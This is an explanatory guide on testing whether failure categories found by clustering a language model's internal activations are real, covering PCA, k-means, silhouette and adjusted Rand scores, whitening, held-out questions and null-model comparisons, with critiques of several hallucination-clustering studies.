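# How to test whether failure categories found by clustering a model's internal states are real

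## What it means to sort failures by internal state

To find out why a neural network makes mistakes, researchers can run it on inputs it gets wrong, record its internal states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and use a clustering algorithm to sort similar states into groups, called clusters. If the clusters look coherent, the researchers may conclude that the network fails in several distinct ways, each with its own cause. But the clusters may or may not match failure categories, which are kinds of error that differ in how the network produces them.

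Two wrong answers can read exactly alike but may need different fixes. Suppose a language model invents the terms of a treaty. It may have no information about the treaty, or it may have continued from a false statement in the question even though it gives the correct fact when asked directly. More training data could plausibly fix the first problem but not the second.

### What an activation is

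Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

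$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer. The attention term adds information from other token positions to give $h'_\ell$, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position for one input.

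Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small open model Akarlar (2026) studied in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, has 28 layers and uses vectors of 1,536 numbers. A twelve-token question produces 28 × 12 = 336 residual-stream vectors, or about half a million numbers. A clustering study usually keeps only a few of these vectors, or an average over them. A common choice is the vector at the last token of the prompt in a middle layer, because attention at that position can draw on the whole question.

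### From wrong answers to named groups

The usual pipeline is to collect failures, record activations, reduce the number of dimensions, cluster, read examples from each cluster and name the groups. Akarlar followed this pipeline but clustered prompts, including some the model answers correctly, and then compared how often the model hallucinates, or produces fluent falsehoods, in each cluster. He wrote 61 prompts in six categories, such as questions about invented people and sentences with a false premise, and sampled 20 answers to each. He took the last-token activation at layer 15, before the model began its answer, reduced it to 20 dimensions and set the number of clusters to five. After reading the prompts in each cluster, he named the clusters retrieval, computation, reasoning, saddle and narrative. Mean hallucination rates ranged from 7% in the retrieval cluster to 83% in the narrative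 cluster.

The reduction step was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first 20 directions replaces each list of 1,536 numbers with 20 coordinates and discards the variation along the other directions.

He used k-means for the clustering. The analyst chooses k, the number of groups, and the program picks k starting centres, usually at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes group. Suppose there are five points on a line, at 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11, with k = 2 and unlucky starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the point at 1 forms one group and the other four points form the second, so the centres move to 1 and 8. The point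 at 2 is now closer to the centre at 1, so it joins the first group, and the centres move to 1.5 and 10. No point changes group in the next round, so the algorithm stops.

No step of k-means can increase the sum of squared distances between points and their centres, so it always ends, though sometimes at a poor solution. That is why Akarlar ran it from 20 sets of starting centres. It also returns k groups whatever the data look like. Hennig (2015) points out in *Clustering strategy and method selection* that k-means penalises large distances within a group, tends to make groups of similar size, and is little affected by whether a gap separates one group from the next. It can therefore merge a rare failure with a compact signature into a large neighbouring group, or split a long, continuous cloud of points into several groups.

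To judge how well separated the clusters are, many studies report the silhouette. For a data point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. For the point at 2 in the example above, $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 8, so $s$ = 7/8, or about 0.88. The silhouette of a whole clustering is the average over all points. Akarlar reports 0.26. A point gets that score when its average distance to the other points in its own cluster is about three quarters of its average distance to the points in the neighbouring cluster. He describes the partition as soft rather than hard.

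Naming the groups is the least rigorous step, since someone who reads five examples and already knows that they form a group can often find a theme. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*. They clustered internal recordings of correct and incorrect maths solutions from eight open models, then asked two other language models whether five solutions from a cluster shared a specific method. The judges also saw control sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters. The judges found a shared method in 77–82% of the real clusters and 6–11% of the controls, so the labels did not come only from a tendency to see a theme in any set. However, a cluster can have a readable theme without having a distinct mechanism behind it.

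### Measuring whether two groupings agree

Much of the later evidence comes from comparing this week's clusters with last week's, or the clusters with labels that people assigned. The standard measure of how closely two groupings agree is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which equals 1 when the groupings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose two runs each divide the same 100 failures into two groups of 50, with this overlap:

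| | Run 2, group A | Run 2, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, group A | 40 | 10 |
| Run 1, group B | 10 | 40 |

The runs agree on 80 items out of 100, which sounds good. The index, however, counts pairs of items. There are 4,950 pairs, and each run puts 2,450 of them together. The number of pairs that both runs put together is 780 + 45 + 45 + 780 = 1,650. Two unrelated groupings with the same group sizes would share 2,450 × 2,450 / 4,950 ≈ 1,213 such pairs by chance. The index is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

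$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{1650 - 1213}{2450 - 1213} \approx 0.35$$

*Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the maximum is the average of the two runs' own pair counts (here both are 2,450). Agreement on 80% of items gives a score of only 0.35 because, with two equal groups, random assignment would match about 50 of the 100 items. A match of 80 is therefore 60% of the way from chance to perfect, and counting pairs instead of items roughly squares that fraction.

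The correction for chance is necessary. The plain Rand index, the share of pairs that both groupings treat alike, is 0.677 in this example. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) contains an overlap table filled with random entries, which has the same plain Rand index but an adjusted index of −0.014.

### Five things "the categories are real" can mean

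A researcher who calls failure categories real may be asserting any of the following:

1. The data have groups: the activations form clumps with sparser space between them.
2. The groups recur when someone collects new failures and repeats the analysis.
3. The groups are not just the topic or wording of the inputs.
4. Different computations inside the model produce the failures in different groups.
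5. Knowing the group improves prediction or repair.

Failures can form distinct groups in one dataset that don't recur in another. In an invented example, a model gives wrong answers to 200 questions like "How many days are there between 3 March and 19 April?", and k-means splits the internal states at the last token into groups of 120 and 80. A plot shows two clumps with an empty strip between them. The team then notices that 120 of the prompts ended in a stray line break, so the last token in those prompts was the line break. The internal states from a clean batch of questions form a single cloud.

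Suppose instead that the same two clusters appear in every new batch. One contains questions with the month spelled out, and the other contains questions with dates written like 03/03. The model's correct answers divide the same way, so the clusters describe date formats rather than types of failure.

So the team rewrites every question in one format and balances the months, but the failures still split into two groups. One group holds wrong answers to which the model gave high probability, and the other holds wrong answers that it rated only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Topic and wording no longer explain the clusters, but the same faulty step, treating every month as 30 days long, causes the errors in both.

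Or the model may have two faulty steps, one that uses the wrong month length and one that counts both end dates, and disabling either leaves the other in place. Even then, the categories would be useless if the team is about to give the model a calendar tool that removes both errors and the categories don't help predict which new questions it will get wrong.

Each item on the list does not always depend on the one before it, because a grouping can be useful without any claim about computation. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) grouped robot failures without using activations. They had one AI model write an explanation of each failure from video and a second model group the explanations. They then used the groups to choose new training data and to warn of failures while a robot was running. Those uses can succeed even if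 the groups do not match the mechanisms inside the robot's controller.

Papers on language models often establish one of the five claims but state a different one as their conclusion. In *Hallucination Basins* (2026), Cherukuri and Varshney clustered final-layer states from hallucinated answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They describe the clusters as compact, well separated and corresponding to distinct types of misconception. The separation is evidence that groups exist, but the same clusters could form because questions share a subject, with no difference in how the errors arise.

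Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposes three types of hallucination with a mechanism for each, such as drift towards generic words when the context is weak. The measurements use the fixed vectors that 11 models look up for each token before any layer runs, so they include no wrong answers. Korun also finds that tokens lie closer to their own centre than to the average of the others, and takes this as a sign of real clusters. But k-means puts each token with its nearest centre, so that result is close to guaranteed. The proposed mechanisms are therefore still hypotheses, and Korun presents some of them as predictions to test.

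The clusters in Akarlar are hard to separate from the topic and wording of the prompts. All 13 prompts in the saddle cluster are false-premise prompts, all four in the computation cluster are arithmetic, and 20 of the 23 in the narrative cluster concern invented entities. He checked whether the activations still predicted hallucination rates within a single prompt category. The correlation was −0.05 for invented entities and −0.20 for false premises, neither distinguishable from zero. It was +0.45 for factual prompts, but there were only 14. The clusters may well reflect different ways of processing a prompt, but the six prompt categories he wrote explain most of the results.

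Goudarzi and colleagues are unusual in testing several claims separately. To test whether the groups exist, they compared each clustering's silhouette score with those of 200 random regroupings of the same sizes. The real clustering scored higher in all 40 combinations of model and problem source, but this test is easy to pass because k-means had already arranged its groups to be compact. To test whether wording explains the groups, they asked the models to solve the same problem by different methods, and also paraphrased the problem without asking for a new method. In seven of the eight models, changing the method tended to move the solution to another cluster, while paraphrasing mostly did not. This is good evidence that the wording of the question doesn't explain the groups. It is weaker evidence against the wording of the solution, because that also changes with the method and they computed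 the recordings from it.

None of these comparisons can establish the claim about different computations. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way activations, and the operations on them, are organised to produce a behaviour. A recorded activation is a snapshot of part of that process, and two snapshots can differ in ways that no later layer uses. Testing the claim therefore requires experiments that change the activations.

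### Two views of a true cluster

Statisticians have long argued about what it means for a clustering to be correct. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, separates two aims. An analyst with a realist aim wants to discover divisions that exist independently of the analysis, as the divisions between chemical elements or biological species are commonly thought to. An analyst with a constructive aim wants to divide the data for some practical purpose, and judges the division by how well it serves that purpose. For example, a company can split its customers into five segments without believing that there are five kinds of customer.

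Defining failure categories by how the model produces the error is a realist aim. An engineer who only wants to route bug reports to the right team has a constructive aim and can stop testing the categories much earlier. The same categories can also serve both aims. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) cite the subtypes of breast cancer that researchers found by clustering gene-expression data, which led to new ways of diagnosing and treating the disease.

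Hennig doubts that the line between the aims is sharp. Even an analyst looking for real divisions has to decide what kind of division counts, because the data alone cannot settle that. In his example, points are generated from five bell-shaped sources whose combined density has only four peaks. The right answer is five if a cluster means a source and four if it means a peak. Akhanli and Hennig (2020), in *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters*, add that four well-separated clusters may form two well-separated pairs, in which case the two-cluster answer may be more stable. Akarlar's clusters have the same ambiguity. Six clusters gave a better silhouette than five (0.31 against 0.26), but he reported five, which accounted for more of the variation in hallucination rate (55% against 40%).

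Real categories can also fail to form clusters. Hennig notes that men and women are distinct groups, yet their answers to an attitude survey may form no clusters. Two distinct failure mechanisms could likewise leave no visible gap in the particular activations someone recorded.

### Failures that differ by degree

Failures may also vary along a continuum rather than fall into discrete kinds, for instance in how strongly the model favours the wrong answer or how rare the relevant fact is. K-means with k = 3 will cut the continuum into three groups, much as it would sort people by height into short, medium and tall. The groups will still have different averages and typical examples, and the cuts may even fall in similar places if the clustering is repeated.

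Akarlar found signs of this in his own data. Of the 61 prompts, 27 produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated answers in 20 tries, and another six just missed that threshold, with only one correct or only one hallucinated answer. He concludes that prompts vary smoothly in how close they are to the boundary between right and wrong answers, and says that his "regimes" describe clustered risk rather than fully discrete internal states.

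A continuum can also be unrelated to failure. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) pooled activations from several layers for both hallucinated and accurate answers, reduced them to 100 dimensions and ran k-means. The points formed a curved horn, which the researchers attribute to how the vectors change from layer to layer. Hallucinated and accurate answers followed the same shape. Two clusters had a slightly higher hallucination rate, but the researchers saw no other obvious pattern in the grouping.

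## Choices to fix before clustering

A clustering study requires many decisions, most of which have more than one defensible answer. A team that considers four layers, three token positions, two ways of scaling the data, two algorithms and every k from 2 to 10 has 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 432 possible clusterings of the same failures. If the team looks through them and reports the one with the most convincing groups, readers can't tell how much of the result came from the search. The simplest protection is to make the decisions before seeing any clusters, or to make them on one part of the data and test them on another.

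### Failures alone or with successes

Clustering only the failures uses every group to separate failures from one another, but it can't show that the differences between groups have anything to do with failing. In the earlier example of date questions, the correct answers split by date format just as the wrong ones did, which a team that recorded only wrong answers would have missed. So each failure needs a matched success, which is a correct answer to a question with the same topic and format and about the same difficulty.

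If the successes are clustered together with the failures, the strongest division may be unrelated to failure, and a rare kind of error may disappear into a large group. A reasonable compromise is to cluster only the failures, then assign each matched success to the nearest cluster centre. If the successes fall into the groups in the same proportions as the failures, the groups probably reflect differences between the questions rather than kinds of failure.

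Failures and successes also need the same processing. Mao and colleagues took five vectors from each hallucinated response, using the layers whose attention statistics correlated best with token-by-token hallucination labels. They took vectors from all 32 layers for each control response. Activations differ greatly between layers, so a cluster in their data could have a high hallucination rate simply because it covers layers they often selected for hallucinated responses.

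### What to cluster

Raw activations are easiest to record, but they mostly reflect what the input is about. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into thousands of regions, each with its own centre and directions of spread. Some regions corresponded to a single word, such as "in", while others covered a theme, such as films or emotions. With 32,000 regions, most of Llama's were still thematic, whereas Gemma's had shifted towards single words. A cluster of failures in raw activations is therefore likely to be a set of questions with similar subjects or wording, unless the team can show otherwise. Grouping failures by the meaning of their text has the same weakness. According to *ProbeLLM* (2026), such groups tend to follow topic and mix different error mechanisms.

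A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Clustering failures by their active features can make the groups easier to describe, since each feature may have a readable meaning. But the features still describe the activation, so they also emphasize content. The descriptions can also leave much unexplained, since Shafran and colleagues could not directly interpret about 75% of the active features from the context.

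Attributions estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. A common estimate for feature $j$ is

$$A_j = h_j \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the feature's activation and $\ell$ is the score the model gives to a particular answer. Suppose a "medieval history" feature has activation 8 and gradient 0.01, and a "negation" feature has activation 0.5 and gradient 2. The history feature is 16 times as active, but its attribution is 0.08 against 1.0 for negation. Clustering by activation would group this failure with other history questions, and clustering by attribution would group it with other failures that depended on negation. The two views can disagree substantially, and Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, found that groups that are clean by meaning can be poor by attribution and the reverse. The estimate is only a linear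 approximation, though, so it can be wrong about features whose effect changes sharply.

The last option is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which describes how training on one example would change each weight. If two examples would change the same weights in the same way, they may depend on the same parts of the network. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences on Llama 2-7B and found that embedding similarity poorly predicted gradient similarity. This suggests that gradients contain information besides topic, although noise would also weaken the correlation.

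Attributions and gradients both require a target answer. For a failure, the team can use the answer the model gave to study what produced the error, or the correct answer to study what would have to change to fix it. These targets can yield different groups, so the team should pick one before clustering.

### Gradient clustering and later tests

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to sort a language model's behaviour by gradients. They proposed that networks learn many discrete skills, called quanta, and that larger models do better because they have learned more of them. To look for these skills, they took 10,000 tokens that a model with 19 million non-embedding parameters predicted correctly, with a probability above about 90%. They computed the gradient for each token, scaled it to length 1 and measured its angle to every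 other gradient. They then used spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities, to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

Several of their choices were meant to make the clusters reflect the model's mechanisms. They left out the gradients of the weights that read in and write out tokens, because those gradients may reflect the input and output more than the computation between them. They used only correct predictions, because a model that can't predict a token may have no mechanism for it. This is a problem for clustering failures, since some failures may have nothing in common except the lack of a skill.

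Many of the groups were coherent. One contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence, with different numbers as the answers. But in most groups, the token to predict was always the same, and the contexts were usually similar. The researchers compared the sizes of the groups with their theory, which predicted a slope of −1.08 on a plot of size against rank. They measured −1.24 and called this within the margin of error. But when they tried the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, it gave a slope of about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4. That error of 0.3 is larger than the gap of 0.16 they accepted as agreement, so the match in slopes is weak evidence that the groups are skills.

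Later work has moved away from gradient clusters. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) still looked for discrete skills, but in the sequence of checkpoints saved while training a small transformer to write out numbers in English.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a closer test, using attributions, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. For each example they scored every connection between the model's components by its estimated effect on the output, reduced the scores to 20 dimensions and clustered the examples with k-means. When they mixed examples of different tasks, such as addition and keeping track of which object is in which box, every cluster contained only one task. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the text of the tasks also differs.

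They then tried variants of a single task. For each variant they found a circuit, a subset of connections that largely reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. In seven of the 136 pairs of variants, neither circuit worked for the other variant, which is their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. The clustering separated the two variants in all seven. For the other 129 pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. Attribution clustering can apparently detect large differences in mechanism but often misses smaller ones. All these tests used tasks the models do reasonably well, so it is unclear how the method would perform on errors.

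### Layer and token

The team should choose the layer by a rule that doesn't use the failure labels. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) fixed a relative depth of 0.7, which is the twentieth layer in a 28-layer model, and used the same layer, sampling settings and random seeds for both of its tasks. A relative depth also lets the team repeat the study on a model with a different number of layers. If the team wants to use several layers, clustering each one separately is safer, because pooling them can produce a shape like the horn that Mao and colleagues found.

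If the team clusters activations from the last token of the prompt, the words of the answer can't influence the clusters because the model hasn't started its answer. The activation is also the same however many answers the team samples. But it only captures the state before the error, and the model may go wrong several sentences later.

The last token of the response is a common alternative because its activations can reflect everything before it. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the tokens stating the answer are more informative about whether it is true. Locating them requires the correct answer or a second model, so the paper uses the last token of the first sentence as an approximation. In a multiple-choice test, however, clustering activations at the answer letter may group responses into A, B, C and D rather than by type of failure.

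Averaging activations over all tokens avoids having to choose a position, but it mixes the whole text into one vector. If the decisive step happens at one token out of 40, it contributes a fortieth of the average. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to distinguish reasoning with a corrupted number in it from clean reasoning. With averaged activations, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, meaning that a random corrupted example outscored a random clean one about 91% of the time. The model has done almost none of its computation at that depth, so the probe was detecting traces of the input. The paper therefore used the last token in its main analysis. Clusters of averaged activations can reflect the same traces.

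### Scaling and whitening

K-means groups activations by distance, and in many models a few directions account for most of the distance between any two activations. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, found that the top 16 of 768 principal components in the last layer of GPT-2-small account for 98% of the variance. How concentrated the variance is differs a lot between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports single activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Akarlar studied, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values like Qwen's, one or two components can explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more moderate figures, with the largest single coordinate accounting for 9% of the variance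 on average and 17% in the most extreme model.

For example, suppose the activations have one direction with a standard deviation of 50 that is unrelated to failure. Along a second direction, two equally common failure types sit 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves a visible gap between them. The average squared distance is 5,000 + 2 = 5,002 between two failures of the same type and 5,000 + 18 = 5,018 between two of different types. These differ by only 0.3%, so k-means will split the failures by their position along the first direction instead of at the gap.

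Whitening rotates the data to its principal components and divides each one by its overall standard deviation, so that they all have the same variance. The averages then become 2.4 and 5.6, and the types are easy to find.

Whitening is risky because it also amplifies noise. If the data have 768 directions and only one separates the types, whitening all of them makes the averages 1,534.4 and 1,537.6, a difference of only 0.2%. Keeping only the top 20 components before whitening would give 38.4 and 41.6, a difference of about 8%, but only if the useful direction is among those 20, and it may not be. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a signal in activations that records how recently a model learned something. A probe could read the signal, yet the two groups overlapped completely on the top two components.

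Scaling can also change which failures look different. Korun wrote prompts to induce three types of hallucination in GPT-2-small. Before whitening, the length of the activation vector partly separated prompts about things the model could not know from the other two types. After whitening, length barely separated them, but closeness to the nearest cluster centre separated the unknowable prompts from those with misleading words. Neither effect was strong. After correction for multiple tests, the first was significant in 4 of 20 runs and the second in 8. A third measure had looked better than both with 15 prompts per type, but that result did not hold with 30. Someone who chose the scaling after seeing the results could have drawn several different conclusions from these data.

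No scaling suits every model. A sensible default is to choose the scaling and the number of components based on how the variance is distributed in unrelated text, and to report the unscaled result as well. Korun did part of this by computing the whitening from 40 separate prompts.

### The algorithm

K-means is fast and assigns every failure to a group, which makes later comparisons simple, but it can't leave out failures that fit no group. Mixtures of Gaussians allow groups with different shapes but have many more parameters to estimate. HDBSCAN finds regions that are denser than their surroundings and may leave the remaining points unassigned as noise. It comes closest to the idea of clumps with gaps between them, but density is hard to estimate in many dimensions, and the number of points left as noise depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size.

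Different clustering algorithms can give very different results on the same data. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model, gpt-oss-20b, that moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They sampled 25,000 sentences from its reasoning, averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence, and reduced the averages to 100 components, which retained 78% of the variance. K-means divided the sentences into 12 clusters, while HDBSCAN labeled 77.1% of them as noise.

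The researchers used k-means because it assigned every sentence to a cluster and, among the methods that did so, scored best on two measures of separation. That is a fair reason if the aim is to track what happens during the reasoning. But a density method left out three quarters of the data, so k-means probably divided a mostly continuous cloud of points into 12 parts rather than finding 12 separate clumps.

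They also compared the clusters with labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, on a scale from 0 (the cluster gives no information about the label) to 1 (the two groupings are identical). Twelve clusters can't match four labels exactly, but 12 equal-sized clusters that perfectly subdivided four equal-sized categories would score about 0.72. The researchers sensibly numbered the clusters instead of naming them.

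The clusters were related to the model's decisions. One of them contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model settled on its final move, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same reasoning. Four clusters were more common where the model's preferred move changed, whether the new move was better or worse. If the team had looked only at changes for the worse, it could easily have called these clusters failure states.

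The study included interventions, although none targeted the clusters. Editing the reasoning text had large effects. When the researchers gave the model the reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning and only 0.13–0.17 to its original move. Editing activations had much smaller effects. The researchers chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens from which a probe could read how settled the decision was, and added a direction associated with a particular move. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations in the stretch with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. The researchers note that the model may still use the information there, but the results show that being able to read something from activations is poor evidence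 that changing it will change the behaviour, and the same caution applies to clusters.

### The number of clusters

The data rarely determine the number of clusters, k, because different algorithms use different criteria for a cluster. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that metaphors about time written by many language models form two clusters. The original claim was based on a two-dimensional plot. In new data on 12 topics, such plots captured only 25–41% of the variance. Depending on the topic, a mixture model gave 22–41 clusters, HDBSCAN 6–17 and a spectral method 4–23. On responses from the original project, the three methods gave 42, 5 and 4. The paper clustered text embeddings rather than internal activations, but there is little reason to expect the methods to agree more on activations.

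A team with a hypothesis about how many failure types exist can use that number as k, the number of clusters. Otherwise it can use a rule that looks only at the activations, such as picking the k between 2 and 10 with the highest silhouette. Rai and colleagues found that one such rule, the gap statistic, split their smaller datasets into too many clusters. The gap statistic compares the tightness of the clusters with that of clusters in structureless data. They instead set k to the number of variants, which they could do only because they had built the datasets themselves. Since no rule is reliable, it helps to report whether the main conclusion also holds at k − 1 and k + 1.

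The rule for choosing the number of clusters, k, should not use the outcome the clusters are supposed to explain. Mao and colleagues scored each cluster by how far its hallucination rate was from 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer. A cluster with a rate of 20% scored 20 and one with 95% scored 5. They then picked the k with the lowest average score.

This score falls as k rises even if the clusters have nothing to do with hallucination, because small groups are more likely to be lopsided by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 responses, each with a 50% chance of being hallucinated, and the program divides them into equal groups at random:

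| k | Responses per cluster | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 48.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 37.7 |
| 500 | 2 | 25.0 |

If each response is its own cluster, the score is a perfect 0. Even if the team limits k to a narrow range, picking the k with the best score favors splits that scored well by chance. The team has then used the hallucination rates to choose the clusters, so the same rates can't also be evidence that the clusters are related to hallucination. The same problem arises if the team chooses a layer, token or scaling because it separates failures from successes.

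The procedure did little harm here. Mao and colleagues still found no clear pattern, even though their choice of k favoured finding one, which makes the result more convincing. Akarlar's preference for five clusters over six is more worrying if the hallucination rates influenced it, because those rates were also his evidence for the clusters.

Using outcomes to choose k is legitimate if the team then tests the clusters on failures that played no part in the choice.

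### What to hold back

The held-back data should be separate questions, not separate responses. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* analysed 8,664 activation vectors on one of its tasks, but they came from 1,508 groups of related prompts, and only 345 of those groups contained an error. A random split of the vectors would put near-copies of the same failure in both halves, and the clusters would seem to hold up on new data. (Treating every token as an independent observation exaggerates the evidence in the same way.)

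The team should fit everything on the exploratory part, including the scaling, principal components and cluster centres, then assign each held-back failure to its nearest centre without refitting. When failures are scarce, it is reasonable to hold back half the questions. With more data, the team can use a third subset to choose k or the layer. Rai and colleagues split their examples 60/20/20 for this kind of purpose.

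The choice of questions also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed their 12 topics before collecting any data, and found that individual models' responses were least diverse on "time", the original showcase. A team that picks its failures after seeing which ones cluster well also gets an unrepresentative sample, and holding back half of those failures won't fix that.

### What to write down in advance

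- What counts as a failure, who or what labels it, and which questions are in the study.
- How the team will match successes to failures.
- What it will cluster and, for attributions or gradients, whether the target is the model's answer or the correct one.
- The layer, the token position and any averaging.
- The scaling, the number of components and the data used to fit them.
- The algorithm, its settings and the number of random starts.
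- The rule for choosing k and the range it covers.
- Which questions the team will hold back, and what result on them would count against the categories.

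## Comparing the clusters with data that has none

A clustering algorithm puts similar points together, so its groups differ from one another even when the data have no groups. To see how large this effect is, take 100 random draws from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with k = 2 splits them near zero. The lower half averages about −0.80 and the upper half about +0.80. The split "explains" 64% of the variance (the exact share is 2/π), which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.60 inside each half. A t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its expected random error, gives

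$$t = \frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/50+1/50}} \approx 13$$

Researchers usually call a t-statistic above about 2 significant. The t-test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the data, but here clustering formed the groups from the same data.

Held-back data don't solve this problem. If the analyst draws 100 more numbers and assigns each one to the nearer centre, the new groups also average −0.80 and +0.80, and t is again about 13. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed this with 2,000 simulated datasets without groups. They clustered one part of each dataset, assigned the rest to those clusters and tested only the assigned part, but still got far too many small p-values. Held-back failures can therefore show whether the clusters differ in something that played no part in the assignment, such as the hallucination rate,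 but not whether a difference in the activations is real, because the analyst used the activations to assign each failure to a cluster.

Training a classifier to tell the clusters apart has the same weakness. High accuracy on new failures only means the classifier has learned where k-means drew its boundary. With 60 failures and 1,536 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split the failures into any two chosen groups, even if the groups were chosen at random.

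A fair test compares the clusters with what the same procedure produces on data that has no groups, which is called a null model. If the team reduced the dimensions, tried several values of k and kept the best, it has to repeat all of those steps on every null dataset.

### A score that is positive without clusters

Korun's taxonomy of hallucinations depends on token embeddings forming real clusters. The evidence for them was the closeness of tokens to their own centre, which k-means almost guarantees. For cluster $c$ with centre $\mu_c$, Korun's score is the average over its members $v$ of

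$$\cos(v,\mu_c) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq c}\cos(v,\mu_j)$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Korun used k-means with 40 clusters. The average score ranged from 0.111 in DistilBERT to 0.276 in MiniLM and was significantly above zero in all 11 models.

Data with no clusters can score well above zero, so zero is the wrong baseline for this score. For example, points spaced evenly around a circle have no clusters, but if k-means cuts the circle into quarters, a point's average similarity is 0.90 to its own centre and −0.30 to the other three, for a score of 1.20. A negative score is possible, because k-means uses ordinary distance rather than cosine similarity, but it would be unusual.

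Data without clusters scores lower in many dimensions, but still above zero. Suppose the points lie evenly in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, and someone picks 40 centres in random directions. The similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, and the largest of 40 such values averages about 2.2 standard deviations. Assigning each point to its most similar centre therefore gives a score of about 0.08, and k-means would raise it further by moving each centre towards its points. DistilBERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so their score of 0.111 may be little or no higher than that of data without clusters.

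Korun also compared the similarity of token pairs within a cluster with that of pairs in the background, and often found no significant difference. Korun attributes this to diffuse clusters, whose members are close to the centre but not to each other. That may be right, but an arbitrary division of a continuous cloud would give the same result. For vectors of equal length, the average similarity between members is roughly the square of their average similarity to the centre, so a similarity of 0.08 to the centre becomes less than 0.01 between members. Token embeddings may well have real clusters, since related words lie near each other. To test for them, Korun would need to run k-means on null data with the same overall shape and compare the scores.

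### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*, used evenly spread points as the null model. Let $W_k$ be the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centres when there are k clusters. The analyst draws B datasets of the same size at random from a box that encloses the real data, clusters each one and computes

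$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W_{kb}^{*} - \log W_k$$

where the starred values come from the random datasets. A large gap means that the real clusters are tighter than the random ones. The usual rule picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus a margin for simulation error.

In one dimension, cutting evenly spread points in half removes 75% of $W$, so its logarithm falls by 1.39. Cutting the 100 normal draws in half removes only 64%, a fall of 1.01. The gap is 0.37 lower at k = 2 than at k = 1, so the rule correctly selects one cluster. If the data were two normal clumps 4 standard deviations apart, the cut would remove 81%, the gap would rise by 0.29 and the rule would reject a single cluster. The silhouette has no value at k = 1, so a team that picks k by the highest silhouette will always find at least two clusters.

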